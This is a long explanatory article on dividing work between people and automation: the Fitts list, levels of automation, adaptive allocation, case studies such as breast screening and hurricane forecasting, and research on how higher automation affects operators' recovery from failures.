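# Dividing tasks between people and automation, and why machine signals are misread under time pressure

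## What are task allocation and signal misreading?

Task allocation, or function allocation, is the decision about which parts of a job a person does and which parts an automated system does. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on airliner cockpits, Eric Johnson treats it as a design decision covering every member of a team, human or automated. Designers may fix the division once, or let it shift during the work as people become busy or conditions change. Signal misreading happens while the system is in use, when a person draws a wrong conclusion from a machine's alarm, label or status display. The two are linked because the allocation largely determines what the person sees and how long they have to think about it.

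Suppose an operator at a warship's radar console sees a contact, an object not yet identified, closing on the ship. A classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, has labelled it a threat. The operator has to decide whether to believe the label and what to do about the contact. Because a person makes the final decision, the classifier is a decision aid.

The decision would be hard even without a machine. *TEWA decision support*, a review of research on threat evaluation and weapon assignment, separates a target's capability from its intent. A crew can judge capability fairly directly from cues such as the size of the target's formation or its distance from what the ship is defending. Intent is more subjective, and a target's velocity is only a clue to it. Rules of engagement also limit what the crew may do. Failing to fire and firing at the wrong target can both do serious harm,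 as two incidents from the 1980s in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* illustrate: the USS Stark came under attack from anti-ship missiles, and the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down a civilian airliner.

### The four stages of a job

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides work of this kind into four stages, each of which a person or a machine can do. The first is acquiring information. The antenna turns, software discards echoes from waves and birds, and a contact appears on the screen. The second is analysing the information, which means combining the contact's speed, height, course and radio replies to judge what it is. The third is choosing an action, such as hailing the aircraft, turning the ship or firing. The fourth is carrying out that action.

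Here is the radar job, allocated in three ways.

| Stage | Mostly by hand | Machine labels, person decides | Machine acts, person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Operator picks contacts out of the raw echoes | Software filters the echoes and tracks contacts | Software filters the echoes and tracks contacts |
| Analysing it | Operator judges what the contact is | Classifier labels the contact | Classifier labels the contact |
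| Choosing an action | Operator chooses | Operator chooses | Software chooses |
| Carrying it out | Operator aims and fires | Operator gives the order and software aims | Software aims and fires unless the operator stops it |

The operator in the example works under the middle arrangement and receives a conclusion along with the evidence. The operator can compare the two if the display still shows the evidence and there is time to look.

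Under the arrangement on the right, somebody still has to watch the automation, even though the operator seems to have almost nothing to do. Johnson describes a similar division for a future cockpit, where the pilot must verify that the automation is working from the right data, though nobody explicitly assigns the pilot to monitor it. This happens because authority, meaning who has the resources to perform a function, can be separate from responsibility, meaning who answers for the outcome. If software has the authority to fire and the captain has the responsibility, the captain also has to monitor the software, a task the table doesn't list.

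### Levels of authority

A machine can also have more or less authority within a single stage. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of authority. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

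The distinctions that matter most to the radar operator are whether the software recommends firing and waits for approval, announces a launch and goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, or acts alone, with or without a report afterwards. An operator who is paying attention and has plenty of time can get the same result with either approval or a veto. If the operator runs out of time, the ship holds its fire when the software needs approval, but fires when the operator has only a veto.

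The length of the veto period therefore matters a great deal, and the published lists describe it differently. In the 1978 table, the computer at level six informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the shortened list that later writers usually reprint, the human gets "a restricted time to veto". A system that allows two minutes and one that allows five seconds would both be at level six of the shortened list, but only the first gives the operator much chance to look at the evidence.

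Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, make several other complaints about how engineers have used the levels. Sheridan and Verplank's title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems and teams. It is also doubtful that the levels form an ordered scale. Software that narrows the options to a few ranks low on the list, but if the operator cannot otherwise know what the options were, the filtering has already determined much of the decision. These are fair objections to treating the list as a design method. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the list was never intended as one in the original report.

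The levels are still useful as vocabulary, and researchers often combine them with the four stages into a single idea, the degree of automation. This degree rises when a machine takes over later stages of the job or has more authority within a stage.

### Hits, misses and the operator's response

The simplest decision aids have two states. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe an alarm system that stays silent while its measurements are within a set range and gives an alert when they leave it. Suppose the radar classifier works this way, showing either "threat" or nothing. Each contact then has one of four outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 contacts, 10 of them real threats.

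| | Contact is a threat | Contact is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier shows "threat" | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 50 |
| Classifier is silent | Miss: 1 | Correct rejection: 940 |

An engineer would probably describe this classifier by its hit rate, 9 out of 10 threats, and its false alarm rate, 50 out of 990 harmless contacts, or about 5%. The number of errors depends on the classifier's sensitivity, its ability to tell threats from harmless contacts, while the alarm threshold set by the designer determines how those errors split between misses and false alarms. The operator, however, sees 59 alarms, of which 9 are true, a positive predictive value of about 15%. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators can form a rough picture of this figure from experience, but not of the hit and false alarm rates.

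All four outcomes describe the machine's output. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways an operator can respond to that output. Compliance is acting as if there is a hazard when the machine signals one, such as beginning the response to an attack when the label appears. Reliance is acting as if all is well when the machine gives no signal, such as leaving a contact alone because it has no label. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other, for example by answering every alarm while still inspecting every unlabelled contact.

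"Reliance" has a looser meaning outside the study of alarms. In the handbook chapter *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt use it to mean how much operators depend on automation to perform a function. That would include a driver's use of a route planner that never sounds an alarm.

Compliance and reliance become errors when the machine is wrong. Complying with a false alarm is a commission error, as when an operator fires on an airliner because the machine mislabeled it. Relying on the machine when it misses a threat leads to an omission error, as when an attacker gets through because no label appeared and the operator did nothing. Both errors may stem from automation bias, the tendency to follow or wait for a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Ignoring a correct alarm is the opposite mistake, too little compliance.

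People can often check an alarm before deciding whether to obey or ignore it. The radar operator might hail the aircraft, or compare its track with a list of scheduled flights. Manzey and colleagues note that some alarms, such as remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts, give people nothing to check against. When a check is possible, it usually takes time.

### Three kinds of misreading

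The most obvious way to misread a signal is to misjudge whether it is true. The operator takes a false alarm for a real attack, or dismisses a hit as another false alarm. With the invented figures above, an operator who disbelieved every alarm would be right 50 times out of 59, which makes the nine real alarms more dangerous.

A person can also believe a correct signal and attach it to the wrong thing. For example, when two tracks cross on a radar screen, an operator may aim at the southern one although the "threat" label belongs to the northern one. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed at Cali, Colombia, after a confusion of this sort. Eric Johnson writes that the chart and the flight computer's database used the same single character for two different waypoints, the named positions that mark out a route. The air traffic controller directed the crew to one waypoint, the pilots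 selected the other, and the aircraft followed the wrong path into mountains. Johnson adds that the pilots failed to monitor the path against the terrain, either because other tasks competed for their attention or because they trusted the automation too much.

In the remaining kind of misreading, people misjudge what the machine itself is doing. The cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. Lee and Seppelt recount that for more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that kept showing the ship on its intended course, until the ship ran aground. A radar display can mislead in much the same way if the radar loses a contact and the software keeps drawing it where its last known course would have taken it. The operator may then mistake this estimate for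 an observation.

Pilots know a version of this problem as mode confusion, in which the automation changes modes, or behaves within a mode in a way they did not expect. On a Boeing 747-400, for example, one button engages vertical navigation during a descent. Depending on the circumstances, the autopilot may then use the aircraft's pitch to follow a planned path, hold a speed or hold an altitude, and the display gives only partial information about which. On the warship, an operator might believe that the launch software needs approval when a colleague has switched it to act unless vetoed. The ship might then fire while the operator is still deciding, even if the label on the contact is accurate and the operator believes it and knows which contact it refers to.

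### Forms of time pressure

Time pressure means having too little time to examine the evidence or respond as carefully as the task needs. Experimenters create it in quite different ways, so a finding from one method may not hold for another.

One method is to shorten the time the evidence is visible. For example, the contact shows for two seconds before a headland hides it. The operator may have a full minute to answer but gets no new evidence, only more time to think about a poor glimpse. A classifier that recorded the whole echo may have information the operator never had, in which case relying on its label could be sensible.

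With a response deadline, by contrast, the evidence stays on the screen, but the operator has to answer before a fixed moment. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears 24 kilometres away will arrive in 80 seconds. The display may show everything the operator needs, but they can use only what they read in that time. Relying on the label saves reading time, but the operator then misses any error in the label that a slower look would have shown.

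Pressure can also come from having several tasks at once, even if none has a deadline. The radar operator is following thirty contacts, answering the radio and briefing the captain, so checking one label takes time from the other work. Manzey and colleagues recreated this situation in the laboratory. Participants did a quality-control job with the help of an alarm system and could check each alarm against the raw data, but checking took time they needed for another task. In one later experiment the researchers made the check more laborious, and in another they left it unchanged but added a further task, so they could examine the effort of checking separately from the operator's overall workload.

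## Which tasks suit people and which suit machines?

The best-known answer comes from a 1951 report on how people and equipment should share the work of air traffic control. Ten researchers wrote it, with the psychologist Paul Fitts as editor. It listed 11 abilities, six at which humans seemed to surpass "present-day machines" and five at which the machines seemed to surpass humans. Engineers call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

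Here are the 11 entries, with the position in 2026 beside them.

| Ability | Better in 1951 | Better in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Machines, with a sensor built for the job |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Machines on many well-defined tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Depends on the task |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Machines |
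| Reasoning inductively, from examples to a rule | People | Machines, where there is plenty of data |
| Exercising judgment | People | Depends on the task |
| Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Machines |
| Doing repetitive, routine work | Machines | Machines |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | Machines, except for trained neural networks |
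| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Machines |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Machines |

The tasks once thought to suit machines still largely do, except for erasing information. Ordinary computer memory still does this perfectly, but each thing a neural network learns in training affects a huge number of its internal settings at once, so nobody can simply delete it.

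Most of the advantages that Fitts and his colleagues credited to people in 1951 no longer hold. They wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that reasons inductively, but machine learning can now fairly be described as doing so. By 2011, according to de Winter and Dodou, computers could beat people at face recognition and lip-reading in some circumstances. The 1951 group expected changes like these and warned that they could not foresee what machines people would later build.

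Improvisation and judgment are hard to score because each word covers many tasks. A radiologist uses judgment to interpret a faint shadow on an X-ray, and a naval officer uses it to decide whether an aircraft is hostile. A machine may do well at one and badly at the other. "Judgment" also mixes ability with responsibility. A navy may reserve the decision to fire for the captain because somebody has to answer for it, even if software would make fewer mistakes.

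### Three ways to divide the work

A designer with such a list still needs a rule for using it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes three traditional rules, as classified by the engineer William Rouse.

Under leftover allocation, the designer automates everything technology can do and gives the operator the rest. On the warship from the earlier example, software would track the contacts, label them and aim the weapons. The operator would handle the contacts the software couldn't label, talk on the radio and cope when the software broke down. The operator's tasks have little in common except that nobody has managed to automate them.

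Economic allocation compares costs, so an operator keeps the work if a classifier would cost more than the operator's wages. The person's job may then change when the price of labour or software does. Inagaki points out that neither of these rules considers human characteristics, so operators may find the work unsatisfying or be unsure which functions are theirs.

Comparison allocation applies the Fitts list literally, giving each function to whoever performs it better. The radar operator would probably still judge intent, while the machine would follow the thirty tracks. This approach at least starts from what people do well, but it needs measurements. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's complaint that the list is usable only with context-specific data, most of which don't exist. The approach also depends on the better performer staying better. An operator who beats the classifier at the start of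 a watch may do worse than it six hours later, or when ten contacts appear together.

Designers can combine these rules. In *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory presented at a conference on nuclear plant controls, designers first ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety reasons for example, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, they have to divide the tasks. Asking what is achievable before asking whether people or machines would do a task better favors leftover allocation.

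### Objections to the comparison

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the lists but rejected the comparison between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou quote his central point, that to the extent a person becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more". Jordan thought people were flexible but inconsistent, and machines were consistent but completely inflexible. On this view, the two are complementary, and a designer should look for ways each can make up for what the other lacks.

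The psychologist James Reason later turned the objection into a paradox: if someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if nobody can, it has to go to a person. This was reasonable when programmers had to write out every rule. With machine learning, software can now learn from examples to read mammograms (breast X-rays), even though nobody could write down all the rules. Machines are also no longer completely inflexible. Whether a person and a machine complement each other therefore has to be measured. It depends on whether they make different mistakes, which also largely determines whether the pair can do better than either one alone.

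Lisanne Bainbridge's objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) has lasted better. She considers industrial plants where a computer runs a process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. The designer may consider the operator unreliable and try to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automation and taking over from it.

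Operators need practice to take over from automation, but the automation leaves them little chance to get it. An experienced operator can adjust a process with very few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. The operator will probably have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

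The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without it.

People also struggle to monitor automation. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and takes more variables into account. Bainbridge asks on what basis the operator is supposed to overrule the computer if designers installed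 it because human judgment wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by experiments on skill and vigilance and by a few cases from industry. In one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The argument is stronger the less often people get to do the work. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. The suggested remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, and says the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences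 of failure are unacceptable.

Fitts and his colleagues had anticipated some of these problems. De Winter and Dodou point to passages in the 1951 report that warn that people may be unable to take over from a machine that breaks down, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose skill at flying by hand. So Bainbridge's argument is a stronger objection to allocating work by the list alone, as many later engineers did, than to the report that contained the list.

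Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, go further and reject the question of who does what, asking instead how to make people and automation "get along together". They argue that such lists treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills. Once the warship has a classifier, for example, the operator spends less time examining raw tracks and starts to learn which labels to doubt, a skill nobody needed before. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their own solutions, including procedures and automation, would work without that variation.

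Dekker and Woods are probably right about what happens after a machine is introduced, but their question doesn't settle whether to introduce it. The designer of the radar console still has to decide whether to include a classifier. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer to this and are difficult to prove wrong.

### A defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory of how engineers have allocated functions, not as a method for making new allocations. They judge it by six standards: plausible assumptions, adequate explanation, understandable parts, simplicity, fit with existing data, and prediction of new cases. They think it captures the most important regularity of automation, that engineers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it. In most systems, they note, machines collect the data and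 run the routine controls while people diagnose and plan, much as the list would predict. They concede that some of its 11 statements may no longer hold. Fitts was harsher in 1962, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The defence supports a modest claim, that designers should automate what machines do better. This claim doesn't depend on any particular entry, so it still holds even though several have been reversed. For the same reason, designers can't use it to work out in advance which tasks those are. It also explains less than it seems to, because leftover allocation would have produced many of the same divisions. For decades, the tasks that machines did badly were mostly the ones that nobody could automate. And the fact that engineers have usually divided work in a certain way doesn't show that the division was good.

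### Moving tasks as the workload changes

All three traditional rules fix the division in advance. Rouse and colleagues began to question this in 1974, during a US Air Force project on cockpit automation, when they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions. They saw no reason to assign a task permanently to the pilot or the computer if either could do it acceptably. Airline pilots already reassign tasks during a flight. They usually steer during takeoff, often let the automation control both course and altitude while cruising, and may take back control of one of them for the descent.

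Adaptive automation adds criteria for when a task should move between person and machine, usually to keep the operator's workload within bounds. Inagaki groups these criteria by whether they rely on events, measurements or models.

An event-based system reallocates tasks between the operator and the machine when something specific happens, such as the appearance of an attacker. The Aegis combat system on warships has a small set of rules for this. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In an intermediate mode, the system prepares the weapon but the operator has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship by itself, because the operator may not have time to act. Such rules are fairly easy to build, but they rely on a guess about the operator's workload, since an attack that overwhelms one operator may leave another with time to spare.

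Measuring the operator avoids that guess. A system can track heart rate, pupil size or task performance, and take over some of the work when these suggest overload. But some people dislike constant monitoring, the sensors can be too sensitive to brief fluctuations, and the system may detect overload only after the operator has begun to struggle. A model that predicts overload from the operator's earlier actions could respond sooner, if someone can make it accurate enough.

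Somebody also has to decide when to switch a task between person and machine. Rouse observed that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Someone with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one. But a computer that can take control without being asked may do so wrongly, and watching for that is extra work.

The laboratory results that Inagaki collects are mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people who decided for themselves when to hand over a tracking task managed their other work more efficiently. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the switch to people might be less beneficial when the workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. An earlier experiment by the same group showed that tired participants were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to. These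 few experiments used artificial tasks, but they tentatively suggest leaving the choice to people when the workload builds slowly and to the machine when it may rise suddenly.

The best arrangement may also depend on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Operators and automation finished fastest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it, but the operator's mental workload was lowest when the automation acted first and reported afterwards.

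### Passing on the difficult cases

People and machines can also divide work case by case. The machine scores each case, decides those where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. On the warship, the classifier might dismiss contacts that are almost certainly airliners and leave the operator only the doubtful ones.

The designer has to choose how confident the machine must be to decide a case itself. In principle, the machine should keep a case when its errors would cost less, on average, than the person's errors plus the person's time. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong decision costs 1,000 units, an operator's review costs 2, and the operator is wrong 1% of the time. Each review then costs 12 units on average, so the machine should keep any case where its own chance of error is below 1.2%. But the cases it passes on will tend to be difficult. If the operator gets 5%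 of those wrong, the average cost rises to 52 units, and the machine should keep cases up to a 5.2% chance of error. The designer should therefore use the operator's accuracy on the cases the machine passes on, rather than the operator's average accuracy. The calculation fails if the machine's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a cautious version of this idea in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the main follow-up results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The results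 include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

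The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, which is why the interval cancers matter. Their rate was 12% lower with the software, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that the new procedure isn't much worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

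The software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram and showed them where to look, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The trial also didn't test software that clears women by itself, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. As a result, the radiologists kept seeing ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, which is a side benefit given Bainbridge's argument.

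At the US National Hurricane Center, human specialists choose among several kinds of computer model, including traditional ones that solve the equations of the atmosphere and, since June 2025, AI models that learn patterns from past data. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that can generate 1,000 scenarios for a single storm. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecast a path to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

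Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, describes two jobs that the specialists do. They decide which models best capture a particular storm and blend them, because a single model can "wildly flip" its prediction from one run to the next. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do. So people help determine the storm's current state, machines project where it will go, and people decide the official forecast.

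Brown describes the work as a manager and doesn't measure how much the specialists add. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the center, told Meszaros that DeepMind's computer model was by far the best-performing one forecasters had ever seen. If one model is that much better than the rest, blending it with weaker ones could make a forecast worse. But the specialists can't know beforehand which model will be best for a particular storm, and a blend offers some protection against a bad run from any one model. The case for their other job, reading the live observations, doesn't depend on how the models compare.

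### Similar tasks, different success rates

Hurricane forecasters can compare their models with years of records, but in newer kinds of work it can be hard to guess which tasks a machine will do well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

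Monitoring and writing serving code are both technical jobs at the same company. The Fitts list might have ranked them in the right order, since monitoring is repetitive and writing complicated code takes some improvisation, but it couldn't have predicted how much better the agents would do at monitoring. A manager who tested the agents on monitoring and then trusted them equally with serving code would be badly disappointed.

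The figures also change quickly. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Dekker and Woods had this sort of effect in mind. As people learn what a machine can do, they reorganise their work around it, which also changes the tasks being measured.

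A success rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to delegate a task, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a person can reliably check the agent's attempt but has to start again if it failed. Delegating saves time only if the check takes less than the success rate multiplied by three hours. At a 79% success rate, the person can spend up to about 2 hours 20 minutes checking and still save time. At 25%, the limit is 45 minutes. This calculation can be misleading for monitoring, where the agent may fail by not reporting a problem. To find that problem, a person might have to watch the whole training run, which is the job the agent was supposed to take over.

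## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

Many researchers think that the more of a job a machine does, the harder it is for people to take over when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. As the degree of automation rises, the work goes better and people have less to do in normal operation, but they cope worse when the automation fails. If this is right, designers can't judge a system only by how well it performs in normal operation.

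Wickens describes an experiment with a simplified version of a NASA robot arm simulator. Participants used three camera views to move the arm to a target without hitting a table or entering a forbidden zone. They steered by hand, steered with an orange line marking the correct path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They had hours of practice and then completed six normal trials. On the seventh, the experimenters entered wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table, and the warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed. Participants performed best with the autopilot on the normal trials and worst with it on the seventh. The line alone also helped on the normal trials, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

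The usual explanation is that people under high automation are out of the loop, meaning that they no longer take an active part in control. After the automation has worked reliably for hours, they look at the process less, so they may not notice a fault. If they do, they may not understand it, partly because people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions they only watched. Noticing and understanding are both part of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. Manual skills may also have faded, as Bainbridge warned.

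### The evidence from 18 experiments

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, by the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees from lowest to highest, counting fully manual work as the lowest. They then ranked them again by how well people performed, treating two as tied if the difference wasn't statistically significant.

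They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 when the orders match perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results. The p-value in the table is the chance of getting an average at least that far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference.

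| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but they measure how consistent the results are, not how large. A correlation of −.337 could come from operators who took half a second longer to recover or from operators who lost control altogether.

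Only the result for routine performance is strong. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and are suitable only when the opposite result is implausible. But automation might well improve awareness by freeing people's attention, and awareness did improve in two of the 11 experiments. A two-tailed test would double each p-value and leave only the routine performance result below .05, the usual threshold for significance. Workload was lower with more automation in six experiments, higher in two, and no different in the other four.

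The awareness figure has another problem. When an experiment did not test awareness directly, the researchers could infer poor awareness from operators' errors, such as following wrong advice. Some of the apparent link between losing awareness and handling failures badly may therefore come from counting similar errors as evidence of both.

### The step from analysis to action

The researchers then looked for conditions that made the trade-off steeper, and the clearest was whether the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. On the warship from the earlier example, automation crosses this boundary when it goes from labelling contacts to choosing whether to fire. Across six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −.90.

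The proposed reason is that choosing an action forces people to keep track of the situation. An operator who receives only labels from a classifier still has to decide what to do about each contact, so they have a fairly recent picture of the scene if the classifier fails. An operator who watches software make those decisions has less reason to form that picture.

This fits the robot arm results, where the orange line did little harm when it was wrong and the autopilot did a lot. But the −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and Manzey, Onnasch and a colleague ran both. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the overall results. The result justifies testing the boundary further, and a designer worried about recovery might sensibly leave some decisions to the operator, as the researchers recommend,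 though they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

Even a well-established trade-off wouldn't mean that designers should automate less. Suppose a highly automated system prevents two more routine errors per 1,000 jobs than a simpler one. Both systems fail once per 1,000 jobs, but operators recover from 90% of failures with the simpler system and only 60% with the highly automated one. With these invented figures, the highly automated system has 0.3 more unrecovered failures per 1,000 jobs. It is still the better choice unless an unrecovered failure does more than about seven times as much harm as a routine error, so it might suit an office but probably not a nuclear plant.

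### The dispute over expert crews

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that results from students with a few hours' training can't guide the design of complex workplaces. The other four experiments used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of these four, worsened in another and stayed the same in the other two. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect.

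Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation form an ordered scale. They cite a US aviation working group that found several airlines had written policies around fixed levels, then dropped them because pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room. Eight crews worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no effect on workload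 or on how the crews handled the fault.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the valve failed, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns an aid that breaks down or gives wrong advice. An aid that still works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one may help more.

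They also object to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings suggested more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because performance hadn't changed. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline in performance. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have detected a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

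These objections mean that the experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect, but they don't provide evidence for it among experts either. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Wickens reports a later experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. When it first gave bad advice, which would have sent one aircraft towards another, they resolved fewer conflicts than when it worked. A display of the aircraft's heights reduced the damage considerably. So experience doesn't protect people from a first failure, but the experiment didn't test how people handled the failure of a less automated aid, so it can't show whether that would have done less harm.

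### What counts as a failure

In 2023 the two critics of the lumberjack effect proposed a list of 13 kinds of automation failure. It included broken hardware, programming errors, bad sensor data, unexpected interactions between automated systems, misunderstandings between people and automation, and slips by operators or their organisations.

A 2024 reply rejected the main objection to the nuclear experiment, because it considered the stuck valve a fair example of what operators face, but it largely agreed with the other four objections. It added that every scenario had involved a stuck valve, so the crews could hardly have been surprised after the first. The reply also argued that the list of 13 kinds of failure mixed causes with effects. For example, a poor control layout may lead someone to switch automation on by accident, which the list would record as an operator's slip. No one has shown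 that people respond differently to the 13 kinds.

The definition also affects how widely the 2014 result applies, because its recovery figure covers only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the job by hand. A radar classifier that stops producing output has failed in this way, and the operator will almost certainly notice. If the classifier keeps running but labels an airliner as a threat, the operator has to discover the failure before recovering from it. The correlation of −.337 gives no direct information about this second kind of failure, but the robot arm experiment does.

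The 2024 reply cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation as evidence that experts are vulnerable, and attributed 58% of the cases to pilots being out of the loop or losing awareness. The list is good evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but it can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because it leaves out flights on which the automation failed and the pilots coped.

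The reply's most useful suggestion is that the crews' awareness rose because they had no competing task and could use any attention the automation freed to watch the plant. If so, the effect of automation on awareness depends on what else people have to do. Experiments on driving also suggest this.

### What drivers do with spare attention

Engineers number the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

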